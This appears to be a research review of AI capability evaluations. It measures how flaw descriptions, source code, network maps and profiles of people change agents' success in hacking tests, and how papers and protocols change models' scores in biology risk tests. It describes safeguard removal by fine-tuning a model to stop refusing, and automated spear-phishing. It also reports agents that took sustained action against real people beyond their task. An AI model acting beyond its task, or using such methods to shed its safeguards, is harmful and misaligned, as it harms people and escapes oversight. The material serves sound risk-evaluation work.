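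The agents in this comparison, however, could already learn about the flaw by comparing the original program with the repaired version. To measure how much this helped, Wijayadi and colleagues withheld the repaired version in 20 tasks. The number of crashes Codex produced fell from 18 to 11 and the number of break-ins from five to two, while its average cost per task rose from $31.42 to $36.59.

The researchers also read the logs of all 26 successful break-ins in the main experiment. In 17 of them, the agent found the flaw it exploited through differences between the two versions. In four others, the agent decided that the repaired flaw was too weak to be useful and looked for a better one.

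So a description adds little for a strong agent that already has the patch, as many attackers do. It might add more for an agent that has only the vulnerable program, but the researchers did not report that comparison.

### Floors and ceilings

Whether informed agents' advantage over uninformed ones has shrunk depends partly on the measure used. The table compares the main results by gap (the informed score minus the uninformed score) and by ratio (the informed score divided by the uninformed score).

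| Test and agent | Without description | With description | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, GPT-4 | 6.7% | 86.7% | 80.0 | 13.0 |
| *CVE-Bench*, best result in each condition | 13% | 25% | 12 | 1.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 35.0 | 3.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 9.4% | 5.9 | 2.7 |
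| Liang and colleagues, GPT-5.1-Codex | 59.3% | 88.0% | 28.7 | 1.5 |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, crashes by Codex with GPT-5.6 | 90.0% | 86.0% | −4.0 | 0.96 |

The description helped GPT-5.1-Codex almost five times as much as it helped GPT-4.1 in percentage points, but it helped GPT-4.1 more by ratio. Both calculations are correct, and they give different rankings because a score cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

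The ratio is unstable when the success rate of a model that isn't told the flaw is near 0%. GPT-4's ratio of 13 depends on a single success without a description. With two such successes, the ratio would have halved to 6.5, while the gap would have fallen only from 80 to 73 percentage points. With none, the ratio would have been undefined, as it is for the BountyBench agent that went from 0 to 55%.

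As scores approach the maximum, a description can add fewer points. An agent that scores 90% without one can gain at most ten points from it, however useful the description is on the hardest tasks. The real maximum may also be below 100%, because better information cannot help an agent overcome faults in the benchmark. depthfirst found that some of the remaining failures on CyberGym came from such faults, such as a description that did not match the patch.

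Suppose, for example, that a description always triples the odds of success, meaning the number of successes for each failure. An agent that scores 3% without the description would score 8.5% with it. One that scores 50% would rise to 75%, and one that scores 95% would rise to 98.3%. The gap between the two scores grows from 5.5 points to 25 and then shrinks to 3.3, while their ratio falls steadily from 2.8 to 1.03. We should therefore expect the gap in points to widen and then narrow as models improve, even if descriptions remain as useful as before.

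The gap between scores with and without a description has very probably narrowed for the best models when measured as a ratio. If the top agent on the Vals leaderboard finds at least 60% of flaws without a description, a description could multiply its score by at most about 1.7, compared with 2.7 for GPT-4.1. The evidence is mixed when the gap is measured in percentage points. It was 80 points for GPT-4, 6 for GPT-4.1 and 29 for GPT-5.1-Codex, and these tests used different flaws, tools and numbers of attempts.

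The ceiling also does not fully explain why descriptions failed to help in CyberBinGym. Codex was near the ceiling for crashes, but it broke into the server in only 24% of tasks without a description and 20% with one, so it had room to improve. On those tasks, the agent usually knew where the flaw was but could not use it to take control of the program, and better information about the flaw's location would not have solved that problem.

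Answering this directly would require running current models at all four CyberGym levels, with the same budget and number of attempts at each. It would also require harder flaws than the original benchmark's, because agents given information about those flaws have little room left to improve.

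## How much do source code and reconnaissance on the target help?

Source code and reconnaissance describe the target as a whole, but unlike a flaw description, they leave the attacker to find the weakness. In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) had AI agents attack the same 20 small programs with and without source code. The agents found the flaw and confirmed it with a working test in 67.0% of runs with the code and 32.7% without.

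### The same programs with and without their code

Ten of the programs were web services, and the other ten were compiled programs that accept network connections, which the study calls binary targets. Each program contained one deliberate flaw, and no two flaws were of the same kind. In both conditions, the agent could send requests to a live copy of the program, and in the white-box condition it could also read the source code. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2) attacked every program in both conditions under five arrangements, ranging from a single agent to a planner directing specialists, for a total of 600 runs.

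The programs varied widely in difficulty, but each was tested both with and without its source code, so a hard program lowered both scores rather than creating a gap between them. The tools, budget and scoring also stayed the same, unlike in BountyBench, where the agents with the full bug report also had a more precise goal. The only other change was in the prompt, which told agents without the code to analyse the target's visible behaviour instead. The gap of 34.3 points is therefore a good estimate of how much source access helped these agents on these programs.

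The code mattered more for the binary targets:

| Targets | With code | Without code | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten web services | 88.0% | 60.7% | 27.3 | 1.5 |
| Ten binary programs | 46.0% | 4.7% | 41.3 | 9.9 |
| All 20 | 67.0% | 32.7% | 34.3 | 2.1 |

A web service exposes a lot about itself through its pages, forms and error messages, and an agent can try the standard web attacks without seeing any code. For two of the web services, every run succeeded with or without the source code. The binary programs exposed much less. One had a privileged password written into its code, and agents confirmed this flaw in 73.3% of runs when they could read the code and in none when they couldn't.

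The 4.7% probably understates what many real attackers could do, because the agents without source code also lacked the compiled program and could only send it messages over the network. Real attackers can often obtain a copy, as the Changsha group did.

The 46.0% may also be too low. With the code, agents named the right kind of flaw in 78.7% of binary runs, so in about a third of runs they recognised the flaw but did not confirm it. All of these cases come from four programs whose flaws no agent confirmed in any run. The confirmation method may be the cause. In the single-agent arrangement, for example, the agent lists the flaws it suspects and fixed exploit probes check them in order, so a flaw that the probes cannot trigger scores zero however well the agent understood it. Without those four programs, the binary scores would be 76.7% with the code and 7.8% without it. Either way, the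 study is a better test of recognising flaws than of inventing attacks.

Extra attempts made up for some of the missing source code. In one setup, three agents worked separately on the same program and the system kept the best result. Compared with a single agent, this raised the score from 33.3% to 53.3% without the code and from 68.3% to 75.0% with it, narrowing the gap from 35 points to about 22. Each confirmed flaw cost an average of 14 cents with three agents and 6 cents with one, so an attacker without the code could easily afford the extra attempts.

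All 20 programs have between 15 and 44 lines of code, while the typical project in CyberGym has about 387,000. An agent can read 44 lines at once, so the study measures the value of code when finding the relevant part takes no effort. In a large project, the agent has to search, which should make the code less useful. But a large application also has many more pages and inputs to probe, which makes it harder to attack without the code. The study cannot show which effect is larger. Its 600 runs also reuse the same 20 programs, so they are not 600 independent cases. For the single agent with code, the 95% confidence interval is 50 to 85%. More capable models have been released since the three in the study.

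### Long code and pointers into it

More material could make a model perform worse by burying the useful part. David and Gervais designed an extension to study this, with two larger programs of 10,475 and 12,860 lines, each with one flaw among a lot of distracting code. The white-box prompt contained the entire source, about 113,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) for one program and 153,000 for the other. The paper describes 60 such runs but does not report their scores, so it does not show whether long documents overload a model.

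How the tester supplies the documents probably matters too. An agent given a folder of files can search for a function's name and open only the file it needs, but it has to process everything pasted into its prompt. So even if pasting in source code lowers an agent's performance, providing the same code in a folder might not.

If agents struggle to find the right part of the code, a pointer to that part should help. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested such pointers in five non-public software environments. The researchers had privately reported some of the flaws, and the developers had not yet fixed them, so agents could not look up a published warning or fix for those flaws. In the limited condition, agents received only the task instructions. In the specific condition, they also received hints about where in the source code to look.

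Most of this evidence concerns repair. The hints raised the average repair score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.111 in two environments and by 0.188 in a third. They made no difference in the other two, where the systems in the study's main comparison of attack and repair scored zero on every repair. Something other than locating the flaw must have been stopping the agents there.

A smaller experiment with the model GPT-6 Sol also included attacks. It compared pairs of runs in the same environment, one with hints and one without. With hints, the result was better in one of the nine repair pairs and the same in the other eight. In the seven attack pairs, it was better in one, worse in two and the same in four, for an average change of −0.095.

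That negative average is very weak evidence that hints hurt attackers. The one improvement and the two declines were each worth 0.667 points, so a single different result could have brought the average to zero. Heldt and colleagues also found that five of the attack pairs they inspected differed in provider or configuration settings.

The repair results may not carry over to attack either. A good repair has to block every way of triggering the flaw without breaking the program, whereas an attacker needs only one way that works. In one pair, both agents stopped the original exploit, but only the agent with the hints also passed the additional security tests while keeping the program working, so it scored 1 and the other scored 0. An attacker would not have needed that extra coverage.

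### Attacking a network from a cold start

Much of what an attacker needs to know about a network is how its machines connect and who can log in to them. The best-known tests are the cyber ranges of the British AI Security Institute (AISI). One, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

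The agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. Its goal is to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the types of steps involved, including reconnaissance, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse-engineering software.

The attack starts with reconnaissance, but the agent has to keep gathering information, since a password found on one machine may give access to the next. The total number of steps completed does not separate the difficulty of learning about the network from the difficulty of breaking into it. The steps also differ in size, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026) notes that later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

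Models improved quickly on this range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the best models in 2024 could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

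In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model with openly available weights. It averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to CAISI (2026). TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts.

The Last Ones contains a route that its designers planted and has weaker defences than the later Zero Energy range. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents on Zero Energy were told only their objective, which was to take administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. They started on a machine with standard attack tools and a network connection, but no login for the company's systems.

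Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models tested hypotheses about the defended services, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This gave them much of the information that an insider could have supplied.

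Because of a mistake in the router's settings, the agents could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. This unplanned advantage gave them a better position in the network but no information about it. The range also had automated protection but no security staff watching for attacks, so the agents could explore without anyone responding. A real attacker with a network diagram might avoid much of that exploration and so be harder to detect, but testers cannot measure this benefit on a range without such staff.

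AISI's two spring reports on its ranges give no score for an agent that started with a network map, credentials or hints. AISI has tried hints in capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker describes people steering an agent between its actions in these challenges. But the effect of reconnaissance on the range results is unknown without paired runs on the same network, one with reconnaissance and one without.

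If testers repeated Zero Energy with a map of the network, the Astra models' success rates would reveal little about its value, because both models already succeed in every completed run. Testers could measure time and cost instead. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Halving the median time would matter to an attacker who wanted to finish before anyone noticed. Success rates would be more informative for GPT-5.6 Sol, which has plenty of room to improve. If it still failed with a full network diagram and a valid login, the obstacle would probably be the defended services themselves.

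### Adding a map and hints

Another set of ranges does vary what the agent knows. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, built eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, and a separate set of 15 web applications with 110 flaws. Each task comes in three versions:

| Level | Internal networks | Web applications |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The address of one entry point | The application's address |
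| 1 | Also a map of the subnets and machines | Also which pages contain flaws |
| 2 | Also specific flaws and other hints, such as where to find leaked credentials | Also the type of flaw on each page |

The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex agent, completed 31.7% of the network tasks at level 0 and 46.3% with more concrete hints. On the web applications, its completion rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0%. As in CyberGym, each level adds to the information from the previous one, so the 14.6-point increase on the networks combines the effects of having the map and knowing the flaws.

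The web results separate the two better. Telling agents which pages had flaws raised success by as much as 21.8 percentage points, even though they still had to work out what was wrong with each page. Finding the right page was the main obstacle. At level 0, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Reconnaissance that lists an application's hidden pages could therefore be valuable even without any information about their weaknesses.

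A map of an internal network may be less useful, because it shows which machines exist but not which are vulnerable. In these ranges, 113 of the 156 machines were decoys that played no part in the attack. Liu and colleagues found that agents spent many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, whereas an experienced tester would have judged which were worth attacking. A map alone would not supply that judgement, but notes on what each machine does might help.

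Sometimes an agent has to obtain documentation about the target on its own. In one network, the planned route was to take over the company's internal wiki, find credentials there for the company's code repository, read the source code of another application and discover a flaw in it. The agents got into the wiki but did not complete the rest. An insider who already had access to the repository could have given the model that code at the start.

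Here too, more attempts could partly replace information. The scores above are averages over three runs, each limited to 500 steps on networks and 150 on web applications. If a task counts as solved when any of the three runs solves it, GPT-5.5 completed 43.9% of the network tasks without hints (level 0), almost as many as the 46.3% it averaged in a single run with hints. On the web applications, it completed 28.2% in three runs without hints, compared with 33.0% in a single run with them. An attacker who can repeat a failed attack would therefore gain less from hints than the single-run scores suggest. However, three runs cost about three times as much as one, and repetition would be riskier against a real company, since the agents often triggered decoy services and left warnings in the logs.

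### Research on people

Attackers also gather information on people, such as the biography that an Iranian group gave to Gemini. Researchers usually measure the value of this information by sending simulated phishing emails to volunteers and counting how many click on a link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues did this with 101 participants in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). An AI system searched for public information on each person, wrote a profile and used it to compose a personalized email. The information was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and the profile was inaccurate for 4% of participants.

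Of the people who received the fully automated emails, 54% clicked. The rate was also 54% for emails written by human experts, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and adjusted. In the control group, which received arbitrary phishing emails, 12% clicked. The groups averaged about 25 people, so one person changes a group's rate by roughly four points. The difference between 54% and 56% is therefore not meaningful, but the 42-point gap between the fully automated emails and the control group is unlikely to be due to chance.

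That gap does not show how much the personal information contributed, because the automated emails also differed from the control emails in content and writing. A well-written email with no personal details might have achieved much of the same effect. The profiles were highly accurate, but accurate details do not necessarily make recipients more likely to click.

To separate the two effects, a trial would need to use the same model to write every email and randomly assign participants to receive emails written with or without a profile of them compiled by the model. A third group could receive emails based on profiles compiled by human researchers. If those emails did better than the ones based on the model's own profiles, the model's weakness would be in its research rather than its writing.

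The click rates are now dated, since the models of 2024 were much weaker at research and writing. Newer agents could also choose whom to approach and continue the conversation after a reply, which a trial of single emails does not test. A trial that allowed this would be harder to contain. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, though their task did not include this.

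## How much do papers and protocols help in biology tests?

Someone who wants a model's help with biology will mostly give it papers, textbooks and laboratory protocols. How much these help depends on what the user lacks. A student who wants to grow baker's yeast in a flask may lack a fact, such as the temperature at which yeast grows best, or a procedure, meaning the full list of steps with amounts and times. If the yeast hasn't grown by the next morning, the student needs a diagnosis of what went wrong. The student also needs the manual skill to move yeast between containers without contaminating it.

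A document can provide facts and set out a procedure. It can also list common causes of failure and describe manual techniques, but someone still has to work out which cause applies in a particular case, and the student has to practise the techniques. Most experiments on supplying papers to models have tested factual knowledge.

### Models that never learned the subject

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving potentially dangerous biology out of the training text makes openly released language models safer. The researchers trained models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on the filtered text. They focused on the training text because anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to remove safeguards added after the initial training.

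The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. On a closed-book test of biology facts related to weapons, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

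For the open-book comparison, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. An expert should know the answer without the abstract, while a non-expert should find the question hard without it and trivial with it. The models then took the test with and without the abstracts.

The filtered and unfiltered models both performed well when given the abstracts, so a low closed-book score does not always mean a low open-book score. A tester who ran only the closed-book version might have concluded that the filtered models were useless on these topics, even though a user could get good answers by pasting in an abstract.

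Pasting in text was also much easier than retraining. The filtered models largely resisted further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. An attacker who needs one fact will choose the easier method, though the comparison is uneven because the abstract only had to contain the answer to one question, while the extra training had to teach a whole subject.

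The experiment is weaker evidence of how much a model would help an attacker. Because each abstract contained the answer, the open-book test mainly measured reading comprehension, and a person with the abstract could have answered without the model. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that if a model can find harmful information by searching, the user could probably have found it too, so the model may add little.

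That objection is weaker when the answer is spread over many papers. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, experts consistently reported that the model could do weeks of reading across several disciplines in a single session. A test that supplies one abstract per question cannot measure this ability, and a model with 6.9 billion parameters would probably be bad at it. A larger model should be at least as good at reading a single abstract, so the main result probably holds for larger models too. But the gap between a larger model's two scores might be smaller, because it would remember more of the answers.

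Multiple-choice questions can also understate how much an abstract helps. On the public test that the researchers used for closed-book knowledge, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. If the new questions had similar patterns, models could have guessed some answers without the abstract.

One safeguard, circuit breaking, did lower the open-book scores. It is extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen topic, and models that had received it often failed even when given the answer. However, no model withstood retraining combined with a supplied abstract. A low open-book score for an openly released model may therefore reflect a safeguard that an attacker could remove.

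### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

A year earlier, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had predicted this kind of result in *UnUnlearning*, which presents an argument but no experiment. The paper concerns unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model after training. The strictest form, exact unlearning, produces a model indistinguishable from one that never saw the removed data. Shumailov and colleagues argue that even this would not stop misuse, because models can also learn from what a user writes in the prompt.

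The paper illustrates its argument with animals. Suppose a model knows that a tiger is a big, striped cat and that a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. The developer then removes everything the model knows about tigers. The model still knows about cats, size and stripes, so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove size and stripes as well, and the model would no longer understand zebras.

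The paper also states the claim in symbols. If *M* is the original model, *M̂* is the model after unlearning and *X̂* is the removed material, then a suitable prompt gives

*M*(*X̂*) ≈ *M̂*(prompt + *X̂*)

In words, the model with the prompt answers questions about the removed material much as the original model did without it.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* come close to exact unlearning, since they never saw most of the relevant text. Their open-book scores support the argument, but only in its easiest case, where the prompt contains the answer. In the tiger example, the user supplies a definition and the model has to work out the rest from what it still knows. Testing that would require questions whose answers follow from the supplied documents but aren't stated in any of them. Shumailov and colleagues accept that a description alone is not enough for every task, so some removed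 abilities might not return this way.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what users ask and what models answer. They expect such filters to be imperfect, partly because a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. They see a possible benefit for companies that keep their models on their own servers. Such a company could leave the sensitive knowledge out of the model, store it in a separate database and connect the database only for users it trusts.

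### When the model has to find the paper

*Deep Ignorance* gave each model the right abstract, whereas Meta made its models search for the right paper. Meta is one of the few developers to publish a biology score both with and without retrieval. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares CWM, a programming model with 32 billion parameters, with three other open models, all released in 2025.

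The LitQA2 test asks questions that usually require one specific research paper to answer. In the open-book version, the models could search a collection containing the papers for all the questions, but they had to write their own queries and pick out the right paper.

Meta said that searching raised the scores "dramatically". On the other tests from the same suite, every model stayed below human experts, even on a test of DNA and protein sequences for which Meta gave the models specialist software instead of papers.

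Meta's search task was still easier than most real ones, because the right paper was always in the collection. On the open web, the right paper may be behind a paywall, and sometimes nobody has published the answer.

Search also seems to help much less when no single page contains the answer. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on two openly released models, gives scores with and without tools on general academic questions. On GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search, the larger model scored 80.1% without tools and 80.9% with them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and much harder set, its score rose from 14.9% to 19.0% with tools. Both tests left plenty of room for improvement. The scores do not separate search from other tools, so the effect of search alone could be even smaller.

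Models already know most of the answers to many biology tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 but quickly approached perfect scores on most publicly described multiple-choice biology tests. Search can add little to such scores, just as flaw descriptions add little for the strongest hacking agents.

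Other reports from 2026 do not isolate the effect of search. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview search and research tools for its knowledge tests, which is realistic but does not show how much the tools contributed. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, came closer to isolating it in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and the model scored about 68% both with and without OpenAI's Codex agent software. If Codex had web access, this would suggest that search adds nothing on this test, but SecureBio does not say in its summary whether it did.

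### OpenAI's open model with a browser

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, to browse the web while reasoning, and to answer biology questions. The biology training data included material from experts.

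The resulting model improved on many biology tests and was very good at written questions. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on a test of tacit knowledge (know-how that people rarely write down) and lower on the other three main tests. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the browser and the removal of refusals, in proportions that varied from test to test. On one set of long questions about making biological weapons, the released model scored about zero because it always refused, so much of the improvement there came from removing refusals. The total improvement therefore does not measure how much the browser helped. The researchers concentrated on browsing because earlier OpenAI work had found substantial benefits from it on biology tests.

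Comparisons between companies were also uneven, because on the long questions OpenAI's models could browse and the rival open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba could not. OpenAI used such comparisons to judge whether releasing gpt-oss would add much risk. The lack of browsing probably lowered the rivals' scores, which made gpt-oss look like a bigger step forward than it was. OpenAI still concluded that the release added little risk, and this bias makes that conclusion more convincing. However, the scores probably understate what the rival models could do for an attacker with a search engine.

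OpenAI partly corrected for this by also testing gpt-oss without a browser. Another open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of those tests. In a separate set of tests with SecureBio, DeepSeek's model did have a browser, and the specially trained gpt-oss beat it by only three to five points on average.

The browser was far less useful for hacking. Wallace and colleagues trained another version of gpt-oss on hacking puzzles, with a browser that blocked published solutions. The model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Unlike many biology questions, which have an answer in the literature, a hacking puzzle usually has to be solved by experimenting on the machine.

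More attempts did not raise the score on the tacit knowledge test in biology, although they had helped agents without hints in the hacking tests. The researchers had several copies of the model answer each biology question and took the most common answer. Unlike a hacking test, this method does not check which attempt is right, so if most copies lack the same fact, they may well agree on the wrong answer.

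### Writing a procedure

Retrieval can find a published procedure, but a usable plan often needs details from several papers, and some may be missing from all of them. The models in Meta's report also did worse on questions about procedures than on questions about facts. The table gives their scores on three tests without retrieval.

| Model | Biology facts (WMDP-Bio) | Steps in a protocol (Meta BioProtocol Proxy) | Errors in a protocol (BioLP-Bench) |
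|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 46.0% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 51.0% | 12.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 50.3% | 25.0% |
| CWM | 78.1% | 43.6% | 17.7% |

The first two tests are multiple-choice, but models have to write their own answers on BioLP-Bench, so some of the drop in the last column comes from the difference in format.

For the middle column, experts wrote 60 full protocols for low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones. In each question, a model must predict the next steps, correct their order or identify a missing one. Attaching the same protocol would make most of these questions trivial, as the abstracts did in *Deep Ignorance*. A better open-book test would give the model a protocol for one set of conditions and test it on another, so that it had to adapt the protocol. Meta's collection would suit such a test, because the experts also wrote variants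 for different methods and environments.

Anthropic tested the harder task of writing a complete protocol. In five runs, Claude Mythos Preview, working as an agent with expanded tool access, wrote one for a difficult virology task that already had a published method. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the experiment. The protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, and none had fewer than three.

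Even with tools and a published method, the model did not produce a protocol that would have worked. But it avoided most of the critical failures, and an expert might be able to correct the rest. A novice might struggle to notice them, because the experts who tested the model found that it presented speculation as confidently as established steps. Anthropic did not report runs without the tools, so the published results don't show how many failures the literature helped the model avoid.

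### Explaining why an experiment failed

Troubleshooting questions usually include the protocol, but that doesn't guarantee that a model can answer them. In BioLP-Bench, for example, the model reads a protocol and has to find the mistake that would make the experiment fail. The best of the four models in Meta's report, gpt-oss-120b, found it only 25.0% of the time.

OpenAI uses two tests of this kind, which differ in what a search could find. ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions based on well-known published protocols. In each question, the model is given a protocol with a serious error added and a description of the result, and must say how to fix the protocol. A model with a browser might find the original and compare the two versions, as the agents in *CyberBinGym* compared a vulnerable program with its repaired version. OpenAI blocked some websites to prevent this.

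TroubleshootingBench uses 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that are not available online. Scientists who had adapted a protocol from a paper had to change several steps. All the scientists then introduced realistic mistakes, such as poor handling of a sample, and described what went wrong. A search can find background reading for these questions but not the original protocol.

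In August 2025, every model OpenAI tested, including those with browsers, scored below the expert reference scores on both tests. The model that Wallace and colleagues specially trained also scored below the experts, although they had created extra practice material for it by having o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet.

Newer models have improved, and at least some of the improvement came from training. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 with further training in the life sciences. On Labwork Bench, a set of questions about how changes to real laboratory protocols affect the results, this version scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. The test data are private, so a web search could not have found the answers. But OpenAI designed both the model and the test, and the training may have resembled the questions.

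Anthropic reports an even larger change on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, where its Claude models went from scoring below world-class experts to comfortably above them within a year. Models can therefore learn to diagnose many failures without a new document for each one. Retrieval may still help by finding similar cases, but none of these tests compares the same model with and without retrieval on unpublished protocols.

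All of these tests also give the model an expert's account of the failure, which a novice may be unable to provide. The scientist who writes the question knows which observations matter and includes them, whereas a novice might leave out the decisive detail or report a mistaken guess as an observation. Experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview found that it tended to build on flawed assumptions instead of challenging them, so a bad description could easily lead to a bad diagnosis. Testers could measure the effect of worse descriptions by having novices describe the same failed experiments and comparing the model's answers with those it gives when experts describe them.

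### Skill at the bench

High scores on tests of tacit knowledge don't show that models have learned laboratory skill. In the test that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, some answers are known only to people who have tried the protocol, while others require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. But once a question writer puts that experience into a multiple-choice answer, it becomes a written fact. A model can pick the right description of a technique and pass it on to a user who may still be unable to perform it.

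The evidence that written help is not enough for a successful biology experiment is mostly expert judgement. Anthropic stresses that a large gap would remain between even a perfect protocol and a successful experiment, because the work in its virology test is difficult even for experts. That is plausible, but the test did not measure the size of the gap, because Anthropic's graders scored documents and nobody carried out the protocols.

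Retrieved material might reduce the practice a novice needs. A photograph of a healthy culture or a video of a technique could prevent some wasted attempts, and a model could choose the right one and answer questions about it. None of the tests above measures this, because that would require comparing people working at a bench with and without the material.

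## Do control groups in human trials get the same information?

An uplift trial compares people who use an AI model with people who don't. If the AI group also receives papers that the control group lacks, the model's measured uplift includes whatever the papers contributed.

The main published trials mostly avoid this mistake. Their control groups could search the internet, and in the one task where researchers handed out a key paper, both groups got it. But none of the trials described here varied both the documents and the model, so they give little direct evidence on how much a model helps an attacker who already has the right files.

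### A worked example with four groups

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 400 novices each have two days to write a plan for growing a harmless bacterium that is difficult to culture, and an expert judges whether each plan would work. All of them can search the internet. The researchers randomly assign them to four groups of 100. One group gets an AI model, one gets a folder with a protocol and three papers, one gets both, and one gets neither. The table shows how many people in each group write a workable plan.

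| | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the folder | 10 | 30 | 20 points |
| With the folder | 40 | 50 | 10 points |

Each row is a fair comparison because the people in it differ only in whether they have the model. The uplift is 20 percentage points for people without the folder and 10 for people with it.

Now suppose the researchers had run only two groups, one with neither the model nor the folder and one with both. They would have found a gap of 40 points, larger than the uplift in either row. Write *S*(neither), *S*(folder), *S*(model) and *S*(both) for the four scores. The gap then splits into two parts:

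*S*(both) − *S*(neither) = [*S*(folder) − *S*(neither)] + [*S*(both) − *S*(folder)] = 30 + 10

The folder accounts for 30 of the 40 points and the model for 10 if the folder is added first. If the model is added first, each accounts for 20. Both splits are correct, but they apply to attackers with different starting points.

The *interaction* is the uplift with the folder minus the uplift without it:

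[*S*(both) − *S*(folder)] − [*S*(model) − *S*(neither)] = 10 − 20 = −10 points

A negative interaction means the folder and the model partly replace each other. For example, both might give the novice the right temperature. A positive interaction means the model helps people more when they have the folder, perhaps because the model explains the protocol. If 80 people with both had succeeded, the uplift with the folder would have been 40 points and the interaction +20. A trial without documents would then understate how much the model helps an attacker who has them.

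The sign of the interaction can also depend on how uplift is measured. If 65 people with both the model and the folder had succeeded, the model would have added 25 points with the folder and 20 without it, which is a positive interaction. But it would have multiplied the success rate by only 1.6 with the folder, compared with 3 without it, which is a negative interaction. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by publishing all four scores.

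Such a trial needs many people, because the interaction combines the random error in all four scores. With 100 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the −10-point interaction would run from about −27 to +7, so the trial could not distinguish it from zero. Detecting it with 80% probability would take roughly 2,500 people in total. Scoring the plans on a scale, or having each person do several tasks, could reduce that number considerably.

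### Eight weeks in a laboratory without a protocol

The largest wet-lab trial gave neither group a protocol. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone (76) or with AI models as well (77). The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

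The tasks used low-risk materials to imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. The researchers told participants the goals but not the methods. According to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, participants had to work out which protocols to follow and which equipment they needed. They also had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

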